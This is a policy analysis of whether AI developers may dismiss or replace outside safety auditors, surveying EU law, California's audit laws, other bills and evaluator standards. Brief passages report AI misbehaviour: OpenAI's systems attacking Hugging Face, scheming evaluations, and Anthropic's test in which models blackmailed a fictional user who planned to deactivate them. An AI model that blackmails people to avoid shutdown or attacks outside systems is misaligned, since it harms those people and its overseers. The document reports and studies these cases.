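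OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved group and ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. These replies address some of the complaints about scope, but OpenAI still controls which employees assessors can speak to.

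Mowshowitz welcomed the four agreements, partly because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's September commitment. His post also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. It may be too early to say whether OpenAI has broken its promise, because the company presents these agreements as a first phase. Evaluators could easily test OpenAI's intentions by asking for a longer second phase with published limits on dismissal.

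The objection most relevant to replacement comes from the commentator SE Gyges, who says developers can revoke embedded evaluators' access at will. The published terms don't settle whether this is true. Transluce says OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, but doesn't say whether OpenAI can revoke access it has already given. Anthropic and OpenAI could answer the objection by publishing their termination clauses, which are unlikely to contain trade secrets.

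Anthropic has compared METR's position to that of bank examiners, whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. The comparison is also weak because bank examiners work for the regulator, so a bank that dislikes their findings can't end their employment or invite a different agency.

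Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, has a broader worry about relying on evaluators' judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra would therefore like companies to publish more of the underlying evidence. That would also reduce what a developer could gain by replacing its auditor, since other experts could check whether the new auditor's milder conclusion was justified. Publication would help least with the evidence that developers are most reluctant to release, such as the examples that Anthropic left out of its August report.

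## What do AI laws, bills and evaluators' standards require?

Under most AI laws and standards, an auditor's independence depends on its ties to the developer, such as shared ownership, staff who have worked for both, or a fee based on the result. Few of them address developers that want to replace an auditor because they dislike its findings. California adopted three laws on AI audits in September 2026, and none of them limits the dismissal of auditors or requires anyone to announce it. The most explicit protection for auditors with unwelcome findings is in a nonbinding open letter.

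### European rules

The EU's Digital Services Act is binding, but it regulates online platforms and search engines, so it covers an AI developer only if the developer runs one of these. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The company chooses the auditor, which must meet three conditions:

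- It has not sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and promises not to do so in the 12 months after it.
- It has not audited the company under the Act for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee does not depend on the result.

None of these conditions protects an auditor from being replaced. Ten years is a maximum, so a company could hire a new auditor every year and still comply. Article 37 also forbids companies to hamper, unduly influence or undermine an audit. A company that dismissed its auditor to prevent a negative opinion would probably break this rule, but one that waited for the opinion and hired someone else the next year probably wouldn't. Companies have to publish the audit reports, which name the auditor, so outsiders can at least see that it has changed. A delegated regulation adopted in 2023 adds detailed rules on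 how auditors carry out and report audits.

For AI models, the main EU text on outside evaluation is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. *AI Audits*, a memo from about September 2025 that compares audit rules in the EU and four US states, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Under Measure 7.4, a developer includes any available results from independent external evaluators in its Model Report, the safety file it gives to the Commission's AI Office, or explains why it has none. An appendix sets expectations for evaluators' qualifications and access, and for developers not to interfere.

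The duty to explain would apply to some dismissals. Suppose Larkfield has signed the Code and dismisses Tern after reading its draft report on the cyberattack safeguards. If Larkfield hires nobody else, it must explain why its Model Report contains no outside evaluation, and the AI Office may learn about the dismissal. If Plover completes a milder evaluation before the release, Larkfield can submit those results and has nothing to explain. Whether the AI Office sees Tern's work may then depend on whether an unfinished draft counts as an "available" result. Ending an evaluation to prevent a finding would also be hard to reconcile with non-interference, but the memo describes no specific limit on dismissal.

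The Commission can also evaluate models itself under Article 92 of the AI Act and appoint independent experts to help. The developer then has no say in who does the work. Under a draft implementing regulation published in March 2026, these experts' independence would be judged on shared ownership, governance, management, staff and resources, and on contracts during the previous 12 months (Uuk, 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*).

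Uuk, who heads European policy at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, considers these criteria too weak. The Commission would only have to take them into account, and experts would not have to declare conflicts of interest. The criteria also leave out research funding, computing access and seats on advisory boards. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency considers experts' jobs in the drug industry over the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority has experts declare their interests over the past five.

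Uuk proposes that the Commission must revoke an expert's appointment if the expert's independence "is compromised, or is reasonably perceived to be compromised". This would require replacement in some cases rather than limit it. Removing an expert with a hidden conflict is clearly right, but the perception test would need careful handling, because a developer that expected an unwelcome finding could try to make the expert seem biased by complaining publicly.

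The AI Office is also working on a system for scoring the evaluators that developers choose. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop in July 2026 and published a report on the workshop in October, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The report says evaluators should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence", and workshop participants suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The report is not binding and gives the AI Office's current views, which may change.

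An evaluator's score could reflect how easily the developer can dismiss it, without a new law. The AI Office could mark down an evaluator whose contract the developer can end at any time, just as it might mark down one that gets half its income from the developer. Developers would then have a reason to offer more secure contracts, because an evaluation by a low-scoring evaluator would be weaker evidence of compliance.

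### California's three audit laws

The California laws are AB 1405 and SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, and SB 1119, which he signed a day later. AB 1405 regulates auditors, and SB 813 creates an optional state credential for them. SB 1119 requires child safety audits of companion chatbots and is the only one of the three that obliges any company to get an audit.

All three laws let the company choose who evaluates it, although Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, argued that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

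#### AB 1405

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Tern's tests of safeguards against cyberattacks do not clearly qualify, but they might if Larkfield had promised those safeguards in the safety framework that an earlier California law, SB 53, requires it to publish and follow.

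The text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) prohibits an auditor from taking on an audit if it has any "interest or relationship" that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't by itself count as such an interest. Auditors can't evaluate their own work, and their staff can't seek or discuss a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit. An auditor also can't assign anyone to the audit who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

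All these duties fall on the auditor. The Act has no rules about who appoints the auditor, when a company can dismiss it, or whether anyone must be told of a dismissal. Larkfield could end Tern's contract the day after receiving a damaging draft without violating AB 1405. The public might not see the draft, because the auditor delivers its report to the company and the Act does not require publication.

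The agency is unlikely to treat an auditor's hope of having its contract renewed as an interest that impairs independence, though the Act could in theory be read that way. Nearly every paid auditor hopes for more work, so that reading would leave almost nobody eligible to conduct an audit.

Two rules would still be useful after an auditor is dismissed. An auditor must keep the documents supporting its results for ten years, so an investigator could examine them later, though it is unclear whether this covers an audit that never reached results. Audit reports must also describe material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. If Plover replaced Tern and couldn't see Tern's test records, Plover might have to disclose this in its report, which could reveal the earlier audit to readers.

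The April 2025 draft of the bill, in LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB1405* (2025), prohibited auditors from disclosing confidential information except for listed purposes, including answering a regulator's official inquiry and consulting another registered auditor. A dismissed auditor such as Tern could have relied on these exceptions to talk to a regulator or to Plover, although its contract might still have prevented this. The enacted version omits both the prohibition and the exceptions, so confidentiality depends mostly on the contract. It also drops a rule that barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it.

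The agency can adopt further professional standards on independence, which could cover replacing auditors. For example, it could make a new auditor question its predecessor, as US financial auditors must, or make an auditor tell the agency when a company ends its work early. These standards would bind auditors but not companies, so a direct limit on dismissal would probably need another law.

#### SB 813

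SB 813 creates a higher tier of auditor called an independent verification organisation. An auditor can apply to the same agency for this status, but no company has to hire an auditor that holds it. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant's operations and management are independent of the company it assesses, and whether it reaches its conclusions free from that company's control. The organisation can accept payment at market rates but not terms that tie payment to the result.

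The Act has no express rule on dismissing auditors, but applicants are to protect their independence "as appropriate, through contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies". The agency still has to decide what those safeguards are. It could require a clause allowing dismissal only for cause, because an auditor that a company can dismiss over a finding isn't clearly free from that company's control, or it could accept a general promise of non-interference instead.

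SB 813 might also reveal some replacements indirectly. Each organisation must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on any funding changes that bear on its independence. If Larkfield provided a fifth of Tern's income and then left, Tern might have to report the loss. But the first report isn't due until at least a year after the state grants the status, so it could come long after Larkfield released its model.

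If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* finds the phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. If they do, developers will have more reason to want a favourable report, and to want the freedom to choose an auditor who will give them one.

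#### SB 1119

SB 1119 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to children to have a child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if that is later, and another every two years. They also need one before releasing a major change that increases the risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes the law as the first in the US to require independent child safety audits.

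GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains two versions of the section on audits. One sets its own independence rules but applies only if AB 1405 does not become law and take effect by 1 January 2027. The other leaves auditor independence to AB 1405 and should apply, since AB 1405 passed.

The unused version would have protected auditors better because it also placed duties on the company. The company could not "participate in activities that may compromise the auditor's independence", and the auditor had to be free to reach its conclusions without the company's influence. Threatening to dismiss an auditor over a draft finding would fit that description. AB 1405 imposes no equivalent duty on the company under audit. The unused version also required auditors to list the people who worked on the audit, which could have helped the state's Attorney General notice that a company had got a critic removed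 from the team.

The dates leave another gap. The first audits are due by the day registration becomes compulsory, so a company could hire an unregistered auditor in 2028. Because AB 1405's independence standards apply to registered auditors, an audit from 2028 might have to meet only SB 1119's definition, which calls for an "independent third-party auditor" without explaining what independent means.

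A company must send the Attorney General a summary within 30 business days of receiving an audit report, and publish a shorter one within 90 days. The Attorney General can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential. These duties make it harder to hide a finished report. They do not clearly apply if the company dismisses the auditor before it delivers a report, and the law does not require the company to announce the dismissal.

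#### The executive order

On 18 September, Newsom issued order N-9-26, which moved the start of the auditor registry up to 2027 and the deadline for SB 813's criteria up to 1 May 2027. Mondaq reports that the order also gave the agency until 16 November to recommend whether verification organisations should work inside leading AI companies. If California adopts that idea, someone will have to decide whether a company can remove those organisations. The agency could begin to address that question in its work on SB 813's "contractual safeguards".

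### Other states and New York City

California and New York considered wider audit duties for leading developers but removed them from their bills. According to *AI Audits*, drafts of California's SB 53 required a yearly independent audit from 2030, until an amendment in September 2025 deleted the requirement. An early version of New York's RAISE Act required a yearly audit with a certification signed by the lead auditor, but a later version dropped the audit before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025. *AI Audits* argues that without the audits, both bills rely on developers' own statements, backed by enforcement after something has gone wrong. The audit provisions would also have been the obvious place for a rule on replacing auditors.

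Illinois's HB 3506 and Michigan's HB 4668, both still bills when the memo appeared, kept the audits. Each would require a large developer to hire a "reputable third-party auditor" at least once a year to check that it had followed its own safety protocol. The developer would choose the auditor. It would have to give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary and publish the full report within 90 days of completion. It could redact the published report if it justified the redactions, but the state's Attorney General could see the complete version. Michigan's bill would also require the auditor to have expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of AI models.

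"Reputable" is a weak test of independence, and the memo mentions no limit on dismissal in either bill. The duty to publish is a stronger safeguard. Larkfield could not withhold a completed audit by Tern and publish only Plover's, unless it could argue that Tern's wasn't the audit the law required. But the 90 days begin only when the audit is complete, so a developer that expects a bad report has a reason to end the audit early. Both bills set penalties of up to $1 million, which may be less than a leading developer would lose by delaying a release.

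New York City's Local Law 144 is older and already in force, but it covers only software that employers use to hire or promote people. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's rules define an independent auditor as one capable of "objective and impartial judgment". They exclude anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, at any point during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The definition doesn't address how an audit can end.

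The law also makes one kind of opinion shopping fairly easy. An employer has to publish a summary of the most recent audit. If an audit in January finds serious bias, the employer can commission another in March, and a better result then replaces the bad one on its website. The result might have improved because the vendor fixed the tool or because the new auditor chose a more flattering sample. If employers had to keep both summaries online, job applicants could see that the result had changed.

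### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Congress has not passed any of the main proposals to regulate advanced AI. MLex (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan and others introduced a bipartisan bill in July, and quotes policy analyst Justine Gluck as predicting that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a federal regulator and arrange for evaluations of advanced models.

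The SAFE AI Act would do the most to change who appoints evaluators, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A developer couldn't dismiss them, though it could still lobby their agency to send someone else. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If that approval relied on an outside evaluation, a developer would have much more to gain from a lenient evaluator than it does now. The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to have a licence, so a regulator would have less control over who enters the market and no licence to revoke if an evaluator gave in to pressure.

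The White House accord on superintelligence is voluntary. In late September, top AI executives met President Trump in Washington and endorsed industry self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. OpenAI has linked its November agreements with evaluators to the accord. It has published no limits on dismissal under those agreements, so it evidently does not think the accord requires it to publish any. A dismissed evaluator would have to rely on its contract.

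### The evaluators' own standards

Evaluators have written their own standards through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs. The Forum published AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. AEF-1 is voluntary and comes with a checklist that an evaluator can complete for each project. Two of its conditions are that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator clearly disclosed any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.

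The condition does not mention dismissal, though a broad reading of "control" might cover a threat to end the work. Evaluators publish the checklist with their reports, so if a developer dismisses an evaluator before it can report, the evaluator has nowhere to publish the checklist. Dismissal is therefore the most serious interference but the least likely to be disclosed in a checklist.

The Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 deals with unwelcome findings more directly. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded to the AI companies' promises to bring in outside evaluators. The signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of Transluce and Fathom. They set out five minimum conditions:

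1. Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and do not tie any reward to their findings.
2. Companies bring in several evaluators with different expertise, who can explain how their conclusions differ.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings and access and "the broader terms of the evaluation". They can talk to the company's board, and redactions are limited in time and purpose.
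4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and others.

The fourth condition protects an evaluator from punishment for "choosing reasonable evaluation methods, discovering information, or drawing conclusions" that are unflattering to the company. It is broader than Apollo's redaction rule, which refers only to findings. An evaluator removed before reaching any conclusion could still argue that the company punished it for its methods.

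The signatories warn of retaliatory lawsuits and ask for funding arrangements that assure evaluators they will still have money after an unflattering finding. They do not mention dismissal or non-renewal. Dismissing an evaluator because of its conclusions is clearly retaliation in the ordinary sense, so the letter's condition on retaliation probably covers it. It is less clear whether non-renewal counts, because the company has not taken away anything it promised. The letter also has no procedure for testing a company's claim that it acted for some other reason.

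The other conditions would make replacing an evaluator less useful to a company. If the company publishes the broader terms of an evaluation, readers can see whether the company may end the work at will. If several evaluators can explain where they disagree, the company gains less by finding one with a milder view. Allowing evaluators to explain their disagreements would help less if the company could choose all of them and conceal any it had dropped.

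The companies have not yet accepted all five conditions. Two months after the letter, Transluce agreed to a project at OpenAI with access it did not consider comparable to an employee's, which falls short of the fifth condition. Evaluators can publish minimum conditions, but if they refuse a project that doesn't meet them, they get no access at all, and the developer may find an evaluator with lower standards.

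Transluce also publishes an independence policy, linked from its *Governance* page. Such a policy can govern Transluce's own conduct, such as which money it accepts, but it can't stop OpenAI from ending a project. It could still help if it committed Transluce to reporting any project that a developer cut short, and if Transluce refused contracts that barred such reports.

Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* makes non-binding recommendations. The highest of its four assurance levels is continuous verification that should work even against deception.

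Letting developers freely dismiss their auditors would undermine that level. A developer willing to deceive its auditor would presumably also replace one that was about to discover the deception. Continuous verification would therefore need a rule that the public be told promptly when verification stops or the auditor changes.

### Criticism of AEF-1's conflict rules

Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (3 December 2026) that AEF-1 makes evaluations look independent when they are not. An earlier post criticised the Forum's members for their ties to the AI industry through donors and former employers, and some people involved in the project responded by pointing to AEF-1.

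The criticism begins with jobs. AEF-1's checklist covers staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors, so a person who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it or is considering a job offer from it can pass. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats an author's interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

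- One evaluator on METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated an OpenAI model.
- A researcher moved from OpenAI to METR and contributed to its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not show the earlier job.

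These examples do not show that anyone softened a conclusion. METR disclosed the job talks elsewhere in its review, so readers could take them into account. But a checklist that produces a reassuring "No" in such a case is misleading, and a question about past and possible future jobs would easily fix it. California's lawmakers chose a stricter rule in AB 1405. If METR's review had been a covered audit by a registered auditor, the evaluator could not have negotiated a job with Anthropic while working on it.

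AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the auditor, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives Goodfire as an example. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire for it. The public announcements do not indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A developer would have a fair reason to reject an auditor controlled by a rival, so a standard that allows such control makes it harder to tell a justified replacement from an unjustified one.

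The post also criticises AEF-1's treatment of family, friends, colleagues and donors, and its inability to deal with future access. In an invented example that combines several of these problems, the founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, who stays at the company. He sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity, and while he evaluates the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

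AEF-1's general condition about disclosing relevant conflicts seems to cover all of them, even without specific questions. An honest evaluator would disclose that their sister works at the company even if the checklist didn't ask about family. Specific questions are more useful when an evaluator doesn't notice a conflict or would rather not notice it. They also make a false answer easier to prove.

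The Forum has had only two days to reply to the second post. Uuk argues for some leniency in a different setting, the Commission's evaluations, because few people can evaluate advanced AI and many of them learned how at the developers. Uuk would let experts with recent ties to developers join these evaluations without restriction until August 2028, and apply stricter rules after that. Even before then, experts would have to publish their interests from the past three years and have no current ties to any developer. The shortage of experts is a reason to be careful about excluding people, but a poor reason for a checklist to omit their most recent job.

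Weak conflict rules can make an auditor easier to dismiss. Suppose Larkfield knows from the start that Tern's lead tester used to work for a competitor, but the checklist doesn't cover it. Larkfield can ignore the connection while the results are good, then cite it when an unwelcome draft arrives. If Tern had disclosed the connection at the start and Larkfield had accepted it in writing, Larkfield could not easily claim to have just discovered it.

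### Which instruments address replacement

The table covers the instruments with the clearest published terms. The entries for the Code of Practice and the two state bills are based on *AI Audits*, and the AEF-1 entry is based on the conditions that Bak-Coleman quotes.

| Instrument | Status | Who appoints the auditor | Limit on dismissal | Notice of dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Law | Platform | Indirect: no undermining of the audit | Indirect: published reports name the auditor |
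| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Developer | Indirect: non-interference | Only if there are no outside results to submit |
| Commission's own evaluations | Law; detailed rules from a 2026 draft | Commission | Developer does not control the appointment | Not described |
| AB 1405 | Law | Not specified | None | None |
| SB 813 | Law; voluntary credential | Not specified | None stated; "contractual safeguards" still undefined | Indirect: yearly report on funding changes |
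| SB 1119 | Law | Chatbot company | None | None |
| Illinois and Michigan bills | Bills in 2025 | Developer | None described | None described |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Law | Employer or vendor | None in its definition of independence | Only the latest audit summary has to be public |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary | Developer, in practice | None stated; "control" might cover threats | None in the quoted conditions |
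| Open letter of September 2026 | Request | Developer | No retaliation for methods, discoveries or conclusions | None stated, but the terms should be public |

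## When should a developer be allowed to replace an auditor?

California's audit laws and the evaluators' own AEF-1 standard leave a developer largely free to dismiss its auditor. A contract clause allowing dismissal only for cause would remove much of that freedom, but it would also make a bad auditor harder to replace, and some developers might refuse to sign it.

### Should contracts restrict dismissal at all?

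Limits on dismissal protect bad auditors along with good ones, and even respected AI auditors admit to serious weaknesses in their work. When METR and Redwood investigated the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described in their report as significantly worse than that of human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A company might well replace any other supplier over work like this.

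However, the investigators disclosed these problems themselves, so readers could take them into account. A for-cause clause also lets a developer dismiss an auditor for bad work. It only stops the developer from replacing an adequate auditor with one that might be better, and the developer can hire the better one as well if it publishes both reports. Being stuck with a mediocre auditor does some harm, but fairly little if the contract lasts a year. The harm would be much greater under a nine-year term like Italy's.

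An auditor with a secure contract might take advantage of it by asking for more money, expanding the audit into areas that merely interest it, or delaying its report while the developer is waiting to release a model. A fixed fee, an agreed scope and a delivery date would prevent most of this. It also helps if the auditor can't block the release, so that if Tern's report is late, Larkfield can release its model and say that the audit isn't finished. Developers currently seem to have most of the leverage. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

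Security is a more serious objection, because nobody can take back a leaked secret. Reuters reports that AI companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at the same time. A developer that suspects a leak can't wait through 30 days of correspondence before acting. But a clause can let it cut off the auditor's access immediately while still requiring it to justify a later dismissal.

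Developers can also limit the damage from a leak in advance. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR's team inside Anthropic works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. This separation gives a developer a better chance of dealing with one careless person without losing the whole auditor.

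Auditors who stay for years may start to see things the way the developer does, and this could happen sooner with embedded evaluators because they share an office with the people whose work they assess. Freedom to dismiss auditors is a poor remedy, since a developer has little reason to dismiss one that has become too friendly. A maximum tenure, like the EU's for financial auditors, would work better. It is also compatible with a clause allowing dismissal only for cause, since that clause protects the auditor only until the agreed term ends.

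The hardest objection to answer is that developers may avoid voluntary audits if they can't end them. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting their report on OpenAI. Their statement also supports protecting auditors from replacement, since it shows that fear of losing future access already influences what auditors write.

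The disagreement depends on how much more auditors would report if they were protected, and how many developers would then refuse audits. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that ten developers each have one serious problem that an audit would uncover. All ten would accept an audit they could end at will, but unprotected auditors would report only half of what they found, so the public would learn of five problems. If protected auditors reported 80% and seven developers still accepted audits, the public would learn of 5.6 problems on average. With six developers, the figure would be 4.8, which is worse than having no protection. Nobody knows the real numbers. The developers that refused might also be the ones with the most to hide, which would make their refusal more harmful.

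This problem mostly disappears if audits are compulsory. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, argue that governments should require audits and oversee the professional auditors who conduct them. For voluntary audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. If every leading auditor insisted on the same clause, a developer couldn't avoid it by switching to another leading auditor, though it could still go without an audit. Brundage and colleagues would make that less attractive by building audits into government purchasing, especially in areas such as defence and health.

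The contract for a compulsory audit should therefore let the developer replace the auditor only for cause. If developers would refuse a voluntary audit on those terms, a weaker clause could let them end it early, provided they announced the withdrawal and let the auditor publish its findings up to that point. That would be a clear improvement on METR's pilot, where companies could withdraw without announcing it.

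### Legitimate grounds

Five grounds are fairly uncontroversial, but most have a milder remedy that the developer should try before dismissal.

| Ground | What the developer should have to show | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Serious breach of security or confidentiality | The auditor leaked or lost sensitive material, or exposed it to a serious risk. | Suspend access and remove the person responsible. |
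| New conflict of interest | The conflict arose after signing, or the auditor had concealed it. | Take the affected person off the audit. |
| Non-performance | The work falls below a standard that both sides accepted in advance. | Give a written warning and time to fix the problem. |
| Loss of a required qualification | The auditor no longer has a licence or clearance that the work requires. | Let the auditor regain it or bring in a qualified subcontractor. |
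| Legal bar | A law or court order forbids the work. | Continue any part that is still lawful. |

A conflict that the developer knew about at the start shouldn't normally be grounds for replacing an auditor. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. There are good reasons to doubt whether a business partner should do this work at all, but Anthropic knew about the partnership when it appointed Accenture, so it shouldn't be able to cite that conflict after an unwelcome report.

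When a conflict of interest affects only one person at an audit firm, replacing the whole firm is excessive. Apollo Research already has a policy of removing anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluations of it.

If a developer can replace an auditor for non-performance, the developer shouldn't control the standard for judging it. Anthropic's standard agreement for independent contractors requires results that are "satisfactory to Anthropic". That is a normal requirement for a consultant, but in an audit contract it would let the developer treat an unwelcome finding as bad work. A better starting point is OpenAI's view that the most useful evaluation reports state which claim the evaluation was designed to test and give the available evidence that the result is valid. A developer could fairly complain about a report that did neither, whatever it concluded. One way to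 check such a complaint is to ask whether the developer would have made it about a favourable report.

A developer should never be allowed to replace an auditor because a finding is severe, since the public most needs to hear about severe risks. Disagreement with a finding isn't a legitimate reason either, since a developer that thinks its auditor is wrong can publish a reply. The clause on replacement should also bar developers from replacing an auditor over its questions or reasonable methods. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter proposes this protection for methods.

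### Hard cases

Disputes over methods are the most difficult, because so many methods in AI safety are open to criticism. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on tests for "scheming", which means an AI system secretly doing things its developers don't want. The institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In one well-known test by Anthropic, models read the emails of a fictional user who planned to deactivate them and was having an affair, and some models blackmailed the user. Most news coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. The researchers replied that extreme examples help to identify real dangers.

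Both sides have a point, and such disputes will probably be common because, as Cotra observes, there are no settled methods for measuring these risks. If developers could dismiss auditors for using flawed methods, they could give that reason after almost any unwelcome finding. Flawed methods should therefore justify dismissal only if the auditor abandoned an agreed method without good reason, or if an independent expert concluded that no competent auditor would have used the auditor's method. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors record their questions, metrics and success criteria before they see results. This would settle some arguments early, though Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to change the scope when they find something unexpected.

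Errors in a draft are a reason to correct it. They become non-performance if the auditor refuses to fix a confirmed error or makes so many that the work as a whole falls below the agreed standard.

A clause that allows a developer to replace an auditor for delay should count only delay that the auditor causes. Otherwise, a developer could create a ground for dismissal by supplying records late. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI was supposed to take two days but took six, over three visits. Reuters reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

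Cost should rarely justify dismissing an auditor before the contract ends, because the developer agreed to the price. An auditor that is about to exceed its budget should have to ask before spending more. A cheaper competitor is a reason to change auditors when the contract ends. A developer in serious financial trouble might have to stop an audit early, but it would also be cutting other spending, and an arbitrator could check whether it was.

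A change in the scope of work is legitimate if the developer no longer needs the question answered. If Larkfield cancels its model, it no longer needs tests of that model's safeguards and should be able to end the contract, pay for the work so far and let Tern report what it found. If Larkfield instead renames the model, changes it slightly and asks Plover to test the same safeguards, it still needs the answer and has replaced Tern.

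### How to detect a pretext

An arbitrator who suspects a pretext has to infer the real reason from circumstances. Timing is the most obvious clue. Suppose developers dismiss 6% of auditors on one-year contracts for innocent reasons, spread evenly over the year, which is 0.5% a month. Suppose also that 2% of developers that receive an unwelcome draft retaliate by dismissing the auditor within a month. A dismissal in the month after an unwelcome draft then has an 80% chance of being retaliation (2 out of 2.5), even though few developers retaliate.

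The calculation assumes that innocent dismissals are no more common after a draft than at other times. They may be more common then, because the draft is often the developer's first good chance to judge the quality of the work. If they are four times as common in the month after a draft, the chance of retaliation falls to 50%. Suspicious timing therefore justifies requiring an explanation, but it does not prove retaliation.

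How the developer has treated similar lapses is often better evidence. Suppose Larkfield dismisses Tern over a lost laptop, but its security records show that other contractors lost 12 laptops in the past two years and kept their contracts. Larkfield would have to explain what was different about Tern's laptop. The comparison should include all contractors with similar access, because few developers have enough auditors to compare. It should also include Tern's own earlier lapses. If Larkfield ignored a lost laptop in February and cited it in May, it probably had another reason for dismissing Tern.

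An arbitrator can also look for explanations that change over time and for steps that the developer skipped. The developer holds most of the evidence, such as internal emails about the draft, which is a good reason to make it prove its ground for replacing the auditor.

Employment law has dealt with the same problem for decades. Under a but-for test, a worker has to prove that the employer would not have acted without the forbidden reason, though it need not be the only reason. The US Supreme Court adopted this test in 2013 for employees who say they were punished for complaining about discrimination.

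Whistleblower laws often use a contributing-factor test, which is easier to meet. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee who reported suspected fraud has to show only that the report played some part in the employer's decision. The employer can still win if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that the employee does not have to prove retaliatory intent. California's SB 53 applies a similar test to certain safety staff at AI developers, but not to outside auditors, because they aren't employees.

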